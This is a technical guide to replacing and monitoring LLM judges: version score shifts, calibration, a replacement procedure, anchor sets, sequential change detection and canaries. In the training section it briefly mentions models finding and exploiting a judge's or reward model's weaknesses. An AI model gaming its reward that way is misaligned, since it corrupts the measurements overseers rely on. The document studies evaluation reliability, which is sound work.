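Teams that rely on a judge model eventually replace it, because the provider retires the old version or a newer one looks better. The quick way is to change the model's name in the configuration and leave the prompt, rubric and pass mark alone. The grader will still return numbers from 1 to 10, but a 6 from the new judge may not mean the same as a 6 from the old one.

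### Three kinds of change

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with a simple model:

score = g(weight₁ × criterion₁ + weight₂ × criterion₂ + … + offset)

The criteria are the judge's assessments of, for example, how sound and original a research proposal is. The weights set how much each criterion counts, and the offset makes the judge harsher or more lenient overall. The function g turns the total into a number on the scale.

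If only the offset changes, the scores move up or down and the items keep their order. If the weights change, some items swap places. A version that gives more weight to soundness will rank a careful, unoriginal proposal above a daring one that used to score higher. If g becomes flat, the judge loses resolution because different totals produce the same score.

Here are four invented items, scored by an old judge and by three possible replacements, with a pass mark of 6:

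| Item | Old judge | Scale moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Items that pass | A, B | A | B, C | All four |
| Action | – | Calibrate | Rescore | Withhold |

When the scale has moved, the team can calibrate, either by adding 2 to each new score or by lowering the pass mark to 4. A and B then pass as before.

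When the new judge ranks the items in a different order, the average score can stay at 6, so a dashboard of averages would show nothing unusual even though A now fails and C passes. Shifting or stretching the old scores can't reproduce the new ones, because either adjustment would keep A ahead of B. The team has to keep the old judge or use the new one to rescore any old items it wants to compare with new items.

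Calibration cannot restore distinctions that the new judge no longer makes. If the new judge gives four items a 7, recalibrating those scores cannot show which item the old judge gave an 8. The team should withhold the new judge until it finds a prompt or a model that tells the items apart.

### Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models on 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already scored the original submissions and identified their flaws. The test set included 48 anchors: 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 not selected for quality. The other 300 were a pool standing in for ordinary traffic. Within each pair, both judges received the same prompt and settings, and the researchers fixed the model files by hash, so only the model differed. They pre-registered their main hypotheses and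 analyses.

The table gives shifts in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. "Separation" is the gap between the average scores of the sound and flawed anchors, also in SD. The last two columns use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Pair | Average shift on the pool | Separation, old → new | Tau between versions | Tau between two runs of the same version (old, new) |
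|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly chance | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.34, 0.76 |

The new version of Qwen differs mainly in its scoring scale. It was more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, and it was better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones.

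Gemma's average score shifted little between versions, but its ranking of the proposals changed. Compared with the old version, the new one scored the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest 0.80 SD lower, and the top third 0.43 SD higher. A better judge would do roughly this, and Gemma 4's scores correlated more strongly with the reviewers' soundness ratings (0.59) than the other five judges' scores did (0.29 to 0.35). A replacement can therefore be more accurate and still make the old scores unusable for comparison. Every calibration formula that the researchers fitted on Gemma's anchors predicted the new scores worse than the unadjusted old scores did.

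The new Mistral version's scores distinguished proposals less finely than the old version's. It gave 93 percent of the pool the same score, but its written reasons were still specific to each proposal. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, without a score, its lists separated sound from flawed proposals better than the old version's did. The code had read every reply correctly, so the failure was in how the model turned its assessment into a score.

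Changing the temperature did not help, but rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored part of the spread. The standard deviation of the scores on the anchors rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.94 for the old version. Both versions also scored 48 samples of Python code, half of which had a bug. The new version was much more lenient than the old one, but its scores did not collapse into a narrow range. A team therefore has to test a judge with its own prompt and on its own kind of item, rather than approve or reject it by name.

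Some reordering happens even without a new version, because judges are noisy. Two runs of the same Qwen version disagreed on 24 to 29 percent of a shortlist of the top 30 percent of proposals. Changing the version added about 12 percentage points of disagreement for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The paper's headline figure for Mistral, that 59 percent of the shortlist changed, deserves caution because the paper's comparison with same-version noise implies about 34 percent. The new judge tied 86 percent of pairs, so the shortlist probably depends heavily on how the code breaks ties.

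A newer model might score differently just because it knows more about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave both versions the same facts about each proposal. The gap between their scores hardly changed, and general facts about the field had at least as much effect as the relevant ones. The facts covered only about 5 percent of the known flaws, so notes from an expert might have more effect. Still, adding background to the prompt is unlikely to restore the old scores.

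### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5

Zhang and Yang then tested their method on two hosted models they had not used to design it, dated snapshots of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the 48 anchors, the average score fell from 5.96 to 5.25, or 0.45 SD. The new version still clearly separated sound proposals from flawed ones, but 12.5 percent of the anchors switched between pass and fail at a pass mark of 6. Under the method, these results call for calibration.

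On 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was larger, at 0.73 SD, and 72 proposals (33 percent) moved across the pass mark. The researchers fitted a calibration curve on the anchors and used it to convert the old scores. The curve can stretch or squeeze the scale but never reverses the order of two scores. After the conversion, the two judge versions still disagreed on whether 42 proposals (19 percent) should pass.

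They computed this comparison only after seeing the results. They had decided in advance to measure how well the converted scores reproduced GPT-5.5's top 30 percent. That measure showed no gain, because a curve that preserves the order can't change who is at the top. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise, since two runs of GPT-5.5 differed on 18 percent of the shortlist, while the two versions differed on 27 percent.

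### Are newer judges stricter?

GPT-5.5 was stricter than its predecessor, and the new Qwen was more lenient. Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking, whose design appears in the section on human labels, found both directions within a single product line. On the 1,000-point Brazilian scale, the changes in the average mark were:

| Old version → new version | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
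| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. With Sonnet 4.6, weighted kappa against the human marks also fell, from .36 to .25, but the correlation rose slightly, from .51 to .53. In Sunkavalli's data, the drop in kappa therefore probably came mostly from harsher scoring and not from a worse ordering of the essays.

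The largest shifts are in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), in which models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the decisions were out. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62 percent and Opus 5.5 accepted 10 percent. On 60 submissions, the share accepted fell by 53 percentage points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. The two Opus versions still differed when told that about 30 percent of submissions get in, with a gap of 79 points on a smaller sample.

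Guo also looked for the source of the shift by removing every score and recommendation from the two versions' critiques and having each version rate both critiques. For Opus, on 79 papers, the change in the share accepted splits into three parts:

−51 points = −35 (the critiques changed) + 14 (the rating of a given critique changed) − 30 (the rest of the verdict changed)

The last term covers the difference between the verdict in a version's full review and its rating of its own critique alone. So the later Opus did more than give the same opinion a lower score. After neutral rewriting, its critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version. When GPT-6.1 Sol checked those weaknesses on 30 of the papers, it found support in the text for 83 percent of the later version's and 87 percent of the earlier one's. The later version apparently found more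 faults, most of them real, though that assessment comes from another model.

These results point in different directions partly because a shift depends on what the old judge got wrong. Zhang and Yang note that the old Qwen had underrated sound proposals, so fixing this made the new one look lenient. The old Gemma had overrated flawed proposals, so its successor looked strict. The shift also depends on the task, since Qwen's shift on proposals almost disappeared on code.

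Guo's figures are also large partly because the models gave nearly every paper a 2 or a 3, and the cut-off lies between those two ratings. If all ratings were 2 or 3, a fall from 62 to 10 percent accepted would lower the average by only about half a point. The comparison also spans several releases. On Guo's main sample, successive Opus versions accepted 82, 46, 54, 17 and 12 percent of papers, so the rate rose once. OpenAI's models accepted between 0 and 29 percent in every generation.

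Nothing here lets a team predict the direction of its next upgrade. It has to measure the shift.

### Newer is not reliably better

A change in severity is different from a change in accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested accuracy on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46 to 62 percent and also improved it on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Of 18 upgrade tests, only these two showed changes that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the sets that compare two answers, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese model series. Most of these tests asked the judge to pick the better of two answers, where a constant shift in severity affects both answers equally and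 cancels out, so the results are compatible with large shifts in severity.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges that decide whether a search result is relevant. Gemini Flash Lite improved fairly steadily over successive versions, while Qwen improved in some and got worse in others. The same upgrade could also have different effects depending on the prompting method.

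A higher average can hide new mistakes. If an old judge gets 800 of 1,000 items right and a new one gets 830, the new one may have fixed 90 errors and introduced 60. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these new errors negative flips. A team should read them one by one, because 60 errors concentrated in refund requests matter more than the same number scattered at random.

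Switching to another provider's judge is even riskier. When Zhang and Yang treated each pair of judges from different families as a replacement, 40 to 77 percent of the shortlist changed.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models rank nine chatbots on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and measured how well each ranking matched the one from human votes. Kendall's tau was 0.89 for the cheap models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna. Voters may prefer the worse answer, so this doesn't prove that the larger models judged badly. But a team that had calibrated its product to users' preferences could lose that match by upgrading its judge.

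The same study shows why a second judge is a poor substitute for labels when checking a replacement. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs of chatbots where the human votes gave a clear winner, but both were wrong on one of those pairs.

### A replacement procedure

The procedure below follows Zhang and Yang's three tests, with additions from the other studies. The team has to run it before the provider retires the old judge.

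1. **Collect two sets of items.** The first is a stratified anchor set, with clearly good, clearly bad and ordinary outputs, all with human labels. In Zhang and Yang's tests, about 24 anchors gave the same diagnosis as 48 for judges that still worked. The second is a random sample of several hundred outputs from real traffic, because anchors can misstate the size of a shift.
2. **Run each version twice on everything.** Suppose the old judge contradicts its own pass/fail verdict on 4 percent of outputs, the new judge does so on 3 percent, and the two versions disagree on 12 percent. Noise then explains only part of the disagreement.
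3. **Check resolution.** Zhang and Yang withhold a judge if more than half the items get the same score, or if the separation between good and bad anchors is below 0.30 SD. A product that is nearly always excellent may deserve the same score most of the time, so the anchors need enough bad examples. For a pass/fail judge, the team can check that sensitivity plus specificity is well above 1.
4. **Check order.** If the rank correlation between the versions is lower than the correlation between two runs of either version, the new judge has reordered the items. The team then rescores old items or stays with the old judge.
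5. **Check the scale.** If more than 10 percent of items change sides at the pass mark, the team calibrates.
6. **Set the pass mark again if necessary.** Human labels are the best guide. Choosing the mark that reproduces the old pass rate keeps the charts smooth but also keeps the old judge's leniency. The team then measures sensitivity and specificity on labels that it did not use to choose the mark.
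7. **Mark the break.** Charts should show the date and both version numbers, with both judges' scores for the period when they ran side by side.
8. **Keep a way back.** The team should be able to restore the whole of the old grader version at once, including its pass mark, and should decide beforehand what would make it switch back.

The sixth step includes "if necessary" because a threshold can be fitted to noise. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They used a confidence threshold of 0.93, the lowest at which the judge's confident verdicts were at least 95 percent accurate on 100 examples. Applying the same rule to the next version would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two examples. The old threshold still met the accuracy target, so they kept it.

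That upgrade was also mild, with the two versions agreeing on 98.2 to 99.3 percent of items, depending on the dataset. Rescoring all 4,324 items cost 14 cents. In one test, the new version still confidently passed 29 of 267 harmful responses, compared with 30 before, so high agreement can also mean that the new version has kept a known weakness.

Based on Sunkavalli's data, if a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two groups of equally good students and charted the scores without a break, the second group would have appeared 133 points worse. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-marked essays removed this false decline on average, although any single calibration could still be off by about 13 points. When both versions scored the same essays, 20 essays were enough to detect the shift at least 86 percent of the time for four of the five upgrades. Detecting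 the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays.

Another way to keep decisions steady is to accept a fixed share of items instead of everything above a fixed score. When Guo had each Opus version accept its own top 30 percent, the two made the same decision on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using their raw ratings. This did not clearly bring either version closer to the human reviewers' scores. Accepting a fixed share also doesn't suit a release gate, since the same share of outputs would pass however bad the product became.

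### How far to trust the procedure

Zhang and Yang chose their cut-offs by convention and wrote them down formally only after seeing much of the data. A check that left out one model pair at a time suggested that the exact values hardly mattered, but three pairs are too few to establish that. The GPT pair was a fairer test because the cut-offs were already fixed. The same was true of a fifth pair, in which the researchers replaced DeepSeek's flash model with its larger pro model. The new judge was 0.42 SD more lenient on the anchors, and the method again recommended calibration, but nobody checked that recommendation on a larger pool.

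A more awkward problem is that the order check, read literally, would have flagged all three open-weight pairs, including Qwen, which the researchers recommend calibrating. It would also have flagged GPT, because tau on single runs over the anchors was 0.85 between the versions and 0.89 and 0.92 within them. In the GPT and DeepSeek tests, Zhang and Yang applied only the cut-offs for resolution and for disagreement at the pass mark. If almost every upgrade reorders items by more than noise, a team can't use the check to decide which upgrades need rescoring.

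A more workable rule is to decide in advance how much reordering is acceptable for each use. A fair amount is acceptable for a live dashboard that tracks an average pass rate, as long as human labels support the corrected rate, but very little is acceptable for a shortlist or a benchmark ranking.

A team that looks only at the anchors can overestimate or underestimate the difference between two judge versions. Gemma's shift was 0.30 SD on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool, while GPT's disagreement at the pass mark was 12.5 percent on the anchors and 33 percent on the pool. This is the main reason to include real traffic, even if most of it is unlabelled.

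The procedure has also hardly been used in practice. The researchers chose every replacement they tested, and they say the procedure next needs to be tested on a replacement chosen by someone else, ideally one from a different model family.

### When to rescore old outputs

Old outputs need rescoring when their scores will be compared with those of new outputs and the new judge ranks outputs differently from the old one. The clearest case is a release gate, where the new judge has to score both versions of the product. The same applies to a benchmark that adds new models to an existing ranking, and to applications that compete for the same places.

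If the new judge differs from the old one only in its scoring scale, a calibrated conversion of the old scores may be enough, but rescoring items near the pass mark is safer. A final decision that nobody will compare with later ones can stay as it is, with the old version number recorded beside it. However, if rescoring with the new judge shows that the old one passed harmful outputs, the team may need to rescore those outputs even if the decisions were final.

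Rescoring only some of the items with the new judge can produce a shortlist close to the one it would produce if it scored everything. Zhang and Yang measured this match on a scale from 0 to 1 in a simulation with the Qwen pair. The old scores reached 0.78, calibrating them on anchors raised this to 0.83, and a method that combined calibration with 80 to 150 calls to the new judge reached between 0.90 and 0.94. Matching the new judge is useful only if it is better than the old one, which has to be checked against human labels.

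### Changing the judge during a training run

The effect of a new judge on training depends on which of the three changes occurred. With GRPO, a harsher scale lowers the average reward on the training chart but cancels out of the advantages, as long as one version scores every answer in a group. If the new judge ranks answers in a different order, the model has a new target and may start to unlearn what the old judge rewarded. If the new judge gives every answer in a group the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

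Switching judges in the middle of a group is worse. Suppose the old judge would give each of four equally good answers 0.6, and the new judge would give each 0.4. If the old judge scores the first two and the new judge scores the others, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm then reinforces two answers and discourages the other two only because different judges scored them. This could happen when an alias moves to a new model during a run, or when a grader falls back on a second model because the first is overloaded.

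Replacing a judge also causes problems for methods that store and reuse rewards, because the stored rewards came from the old judge. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this in a related setting, where a language model repeatedly revised the weights of one part of the reward during training. Training failed even though that part was only about 5 percent as large as the main reward, and the paper attributes the failure to the revisions rather than its size.

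*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on chemistry models, avoided the problem by freezing the judge for the whole run. A frozen judge also makes it easier to tell why the model improved, but it gives the model more time to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Some developers therefore replace the reward model between rounds of training. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), models exploited the reward less in later rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. The most robust approach was to start each round from the original model, though this limits how far the model can move. A fresh start probably helps because a model that continues from the last round keeps any habits it learned from the previous reward.

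A team that has to change judges should do it between training steps, at a saved checkpoint. Before resuming, it can score a sample of saved answers with both versions and record the step at which it switched. After a version update, Lee and colleagues repeat their offline checks and also test the new version in actual training runs, since some failures appear only once a model is optimising against the judge. For a completely different judge, they add a new human audit.

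### The shelf life of fine-tuned judges

A judge can also become outdated without changing. Many teams fine-tune a small model on examples of good and bad judgments, which gives them a cheap judge that no provider can alter. But those examples contain answers from the models available at the time, and later models write differently.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test pair held one correct and one incorrect answer to a difficult mathematics problem, and a judge had to pick the correct one regardless of which was shown first. All nine combinations of three base models and three training methods did worse on the newer models' answers.

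Part of that drop may reflect harder material, since a strong model's mistakes can be more difficult to spot. To separate this from outdated training, the researchers also trained judges on the newer answers and gave them the same test. These judges did better in every case. The largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for the biggest judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of good and bad judgments. Judges trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning gained little.

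Replacing the old judge with a retrained one slightly lowered accuracy on the older models' answers when the training included supervised fine-tuning, and raised it when the training used DPO alone. Training the existing judge further on newer answers also worked well, and for two of the three base models, the resulting judge nearly matched one trained on the newer answers from the start.

The judges also generally did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, even when the answers came from the same models. A team that validates a fine-tuned judge on its training questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy, so the anchor set should contain only questions absent from that training. The experiments covered problems with a known right answer and judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters, so the size of the decline could be quite different for qualities such as tone or helpfulness.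 Singh and colleagues found no pattern that predicts which judges will decline least, and they recommend testing each one. A team with a fine-tuned judge should do this whenever the product moves to a new model, even if the judge has not changed.

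## Monitoring a judge and re-validating it

When the average score on a live product falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. A team that guesses wrong will roll back a product that was working well or dismiss a real decline as a change in the judge. Pinning the judge model to a snapshot makes such a change less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Re-scoring the anchor set

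To find out which it was, the team has the current judge re-score the anchor set, which changes to the product can't affect. Suppose the average on live replies falls from 7.8 to 7.3. At launch, the judge scored the anchors 0.2 points above the human labels on average. The team re-scores them and compares the gap:

| Gap on the anchors now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| +0.2 | The judge is the same, so the live replies have changed |
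| −0.3 | The judge is half a point stricter, which accounts for the whole fall |
| 0.0 | The judge is 0.2 points stricter, and the other 0.3 probably comes from the live replies |

The last row is only an estimate, because a judge can shift by different amounts on anchors and on live traffic, as the Gemma judge did in the previous section.

A team can detect a change in the judge without human labels, because the labels cancel out when the old gap is subtracted from the new one, leaving the new score minus the old score. Labels help the team decide whether the change is welcome. In the last row, the judge's scores now match the human labels on average, so the team may prefer to keep the changed judge and recalibrate.

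The team should also track the spread of the anchor scores and how the judge ranks the anchors. The average alone would not have revealed that the new Mistral judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gave most proposals the same score.

### How many anchors a team needs

The number depends on how small a shift the team wants to detect and how erratically the judge's scores move from one anchor to the next. For each anchor, the team subtracts the old score from the new one to get a paired difference. The required number is then roughly:

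n ≈ 7.85 × variance of the paired differences / (smallest shift that matters)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated with the unrounded values. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting a shift of the chosen size.

If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 60 points and the smallest shift that matters is 19 points, the formula gives 7.85 × 3,600 / 361, or about 78 anchors. Detecting a shift half that size would take four times as many anchors.

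Scoring the same items each time saves much labelling. The variances Sunkavalli reports for the Brazilian essays imply that a team comparing two separate random samples would need over 800 essays in each to detect the same 19 points, because the essays differ so much in quality.

The formula fits the result in the previous section, where 20 anchors were usually enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five version changes. With a standard deviation of 60, 20 anchors are enough to detect a shift of about 38 points, and those four changes were all at least 45 points.

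Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 anchors. That is more than 78 because 100 anchors gave a 99 percent chance of detection instead of 80 percent. The standard deviation of the paired differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the five changes, and was probably near 47 for this one. At 47, the formula gives only 48 anchors for 80 percent power.

Each score in that test was the average of three calls. Single calls are noisier, and based on the average noise in Sunkavalli's data, the example would need about 133 anchors instead of 78 if it used them. A team with few labelled items can partly compensate by averaging more calls per item, although extra calls don't reduce the variance that comes from real differences between the two versions.

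Monitoring the judge's agreement with human labels is less efficient than monitoring its average score. With 20 anchors, a monitor based on weighted kappa had a 77 percent chance of detecting the largest shift, 133 points. Weighted kappa also doesn't show the direction or size of the shift, and the team needs both to recalibrate.

### Why frequent testing causes false alarms

A test's 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to each run. If the judge never changes and the team runs 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent, and the average number of false alarms is 2.6.

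In practice, weekly tests are not fully independent, because they all compare new scores with the same starting scores. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is therefore usually below 93 percent, but one unlucky set of starting scores can cause false alarms for weeks. Averaging several runs to get the starting scores reduces that risk.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the tests, so that each has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent and the rate for the whole year stays below 5 percent. However, in the earlier example the stricter test needs about 171 anchors instead of 78, and the team has to decide in advance how many tests it will run.

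Testing after every new score is worse. Li describes a common practice of running a significance test at the 5 percent level each time a score arrives, comparing the judge's recent anchor scores with their starting level. On simulated streams with no change in the judge, this rolling test gave a false alarm 75 percent of the time. In 16 of the 60 streams where the judge did change, it raised an alarm before the change.

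### Attributing a drop to the product or the judge

Li's method lets a team check after every score without accumulating false alarms. It keeps a running total of evidence that the judge has changed, which starts at 1. After each re-scored anchor, the program updates it:

new total = old total × [1 + bet × (usual gap − current gap)]

The gap is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means they agree. The bet controls how strongly one anchor can move the total, and the program must set it before reading the new score. If the judge has not changed, the gap varies around its usual value and the multiplier averages exactly 1. If the judge has become stricter, the gap is usually lower and the total tends to grow. A second total with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge.

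The running total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching $10, however long the game lasts. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to evaluating models, gives the general rule that an alarm threshold of 1/α has a false-alarm probability of at most α, no matter how often anyone checks the total. A team that accepts a 10 percent chance of ever getting a false alarm can therefore set the threshold at 10.

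The threshold has to be higher when there are several totals. On one of Li's datasets, the judge scored five criteria, and each needed one total for each direction, which made ten totals and a threshold of 100.

Suppose the usual gap is 0.50, the bet is 1, and the judge becomes stricter so that the gap falls to 0.40. Each anchor then multiplies the total by 1.1, and the total passes 100 at the 49th anchor. If the judge re-scores one anchor for every five live outputs, the alarm comes after about 245 live outputs. In practice the gaps vary and the program adjusts the bet as scores come in, so the delay will differ.

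A separate set of totals tracks the live product and raises an alarm if the judge's scores for any topic and criterion fall more than 0.05 below normal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li kept the topics separate because a monitor that pooled them never detected a mild decline confined to one topic.

A stricter judge can set off the product alarm too, since it also lowers the scores on live outputs. The method therefore waits for a set number of outputs after a product alarm, called the guard window, to see whether the anchors raise an alarm as well. With a guard window of 300 outputs, the verdicts work like this:

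| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| None | At output 735 | Judge |
| At output 600 | At output 735 | Judge |
| At output 600 | None by output 900 | System (the product) |

With a window of only 50 outputs, the verdict in the third row would be "system", which would be wrong if the judge had changed. A longer window prevents more of these errors but delays the verdict when the product is the cause.

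### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 outputs. If a stream included a change, it came after the 300th output. A cheap judge scored every output, and a stronger one scored 30 percent of them. The stronger judge also re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five outputs. The two datasets were HelpSteer2, which contains assistant answers, and TL;DR, which contains summaries.

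| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Version changes detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Prompt changes correctly attributed, window of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Prompt changes correctly attributed, window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product declines correctly attributed | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| False alarms from the anchors when nothing changed | 3 percent | 3 percent |
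| False alarms from the rolling test when nothing changed | 75 percent | 67 percent |

For the version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through the stream. This was a planned swap between two real models, not an update that Google made without notice. The new judge was more lenient by at most 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the median alarm came about 500 outputs after the change. Two of the 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 probably came before the change, since Li reports a 97 percent detection rate elsewhere in the paper.

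None of the version changes led to a "system" verdict, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the product alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises scores.

The prompt change is a harder test because it lowered the scores. Li kept the same model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse, and Li still counted "judge" as the correct verdict. A "judge" verdict therefore leaves open whether the product got worse, and the team can't trust the product alarm until it recalibrates the judge or has people label some recent outputs.

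A verdict of "none" can also be wrong. On HelpSteer2, the method missed 17 of the 60 product declines and attributed two to the judge.

Having too few anchors slows detection and can also make the method blame the product for a change in the judge. With 50 anchors, one re-scoring per 20 outputs and a window of 50, the product alarm usually came long before the anchor alarm. As a result, in a test with an artificially stricter judge, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the product. Li recommends choosing the product monitor first, then using enough anchors to detect a judge change before that monitor responds to it, and then widening the window to deal with the remaining errors.

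The main setup cost about 64 percent as much as having the strong judge score every output, or 68 to 71 percent on HelpSteer2 with the 300-output window. At the paper's prices, that is about $1.00 to $1.11 per 1,000 outputs, including 31 cents for re-scoring the anchors, compared with $1.56 when the strong judge scores everything. A cheaper setup cost 21 percent as much as the strong judge but missed most product declines. These figures exclude the cost of labelling the anchors.

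The tests cover two judge changes and a single stream length, all with Google's models. The anchor totals combine all topics, so a judge that became stricter only on, say, medical questions would take longer to detect.

### Identity canaries

An identity canary is a fixed input that a team regularly sends to the judge to check whether the same model is still answering. The check needs no human labels. In the essay audit, Sunkavalli had every judge score 12 fixed essays at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, between days and at the end. A change in the pattern of scores would have stopped the study and voided the affected data.

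Partway through the study, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and stopped serving it to accounts like Sunkavalli's. The canaries revealed this at the next check, when all 12 requests failed. Because the model was unavailable, only eleven of the twelve judges marked the English essays. Any ordinary request would have failed too, so this is little evidence of how well such canaries detect a silent change in scoring, which was their purpose. It does show that a team can lose its judge before comparing it with a replacement.

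Cheaper canaries can detect changes in the model itself without having it grade anything. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly from call to call, so the researchers compared averages over many calls. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and in laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

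The researchers monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were among the 19 models from OpenAI's own service, and 34 involved open-weight models. A team that chose an open-weight judge for its stability should therefore check what its host is running. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, one host, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details.

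Only 23 percent of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the reply's text. It looks for short prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and one of the two answers disappears.

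The method sends five such prompts three times each. A prompt that normally gives two answers equally often will give three identical replies by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of that happening with all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 hosted models. One host, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its changelog. It had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per model a year.

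These canaries are so sensitive that they respond even to changes that don't affect scores, such as new hardware. They also can't detect edits to the team's own prompt or the code that reads the judge's replies, because they bypass both. It makes sense to run them every hour and re-score the whole anchor set whenever one raises an alarm. At Li's prices, scoring 78 anchors three times costs about 37 cents.

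### When to re-validate

Re-validation repeats the earlier check against human labels, with new labels where the old ones no longer apply. Camuffo and colleagues advise re-running a fixed audit set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings change. They also suggest periodic checks, such as quarterly ones, and pausing or rolling back if reliability falls materially. Their advice is for researchers who use language models to label text, and they haven't tested whether a quarter is the right interval. For a production grader, the interval should depend on how much harm a bad score could do before the next check.

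Some changes should trigger a check immediately:

| Trigger | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| New judge model or provider | Follow the replacement procedure in the previous section |
| New prompt, rubric or sampling settings | Re-score all anchors, then measure sensitivity and specificity again |
| New language | Collect human labels in that language and calibrate separately |
| New user group or subject | Label a sample from that group and compare its error rates with the rest |
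| New model behind the product | Label a sample of the new model's outputs |
| New company policy | Correct the rubric and the affected labels before re-scoring |
| More human overrides | Label a random sample to find out whether the judge, the outputs or the reviewers have changed |

Even small prompt edits belong in the table. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that minimal prompt changes can suddenly produce replies in the wrong format, and that changing the judge's prompt can alter an evaluation's conclusions. Larger edits can matter as much as a new model. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same essays, the judges' severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks.

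A calibration may not carry over to a new language either. Between the Portuguese and English essays, severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations, depending on the judge. The two sets also differed in scale, type of essay and student population, so language may not be the only cause. A calibration may still fail to carry over when a team launches in a new country, because these things may all change at once.

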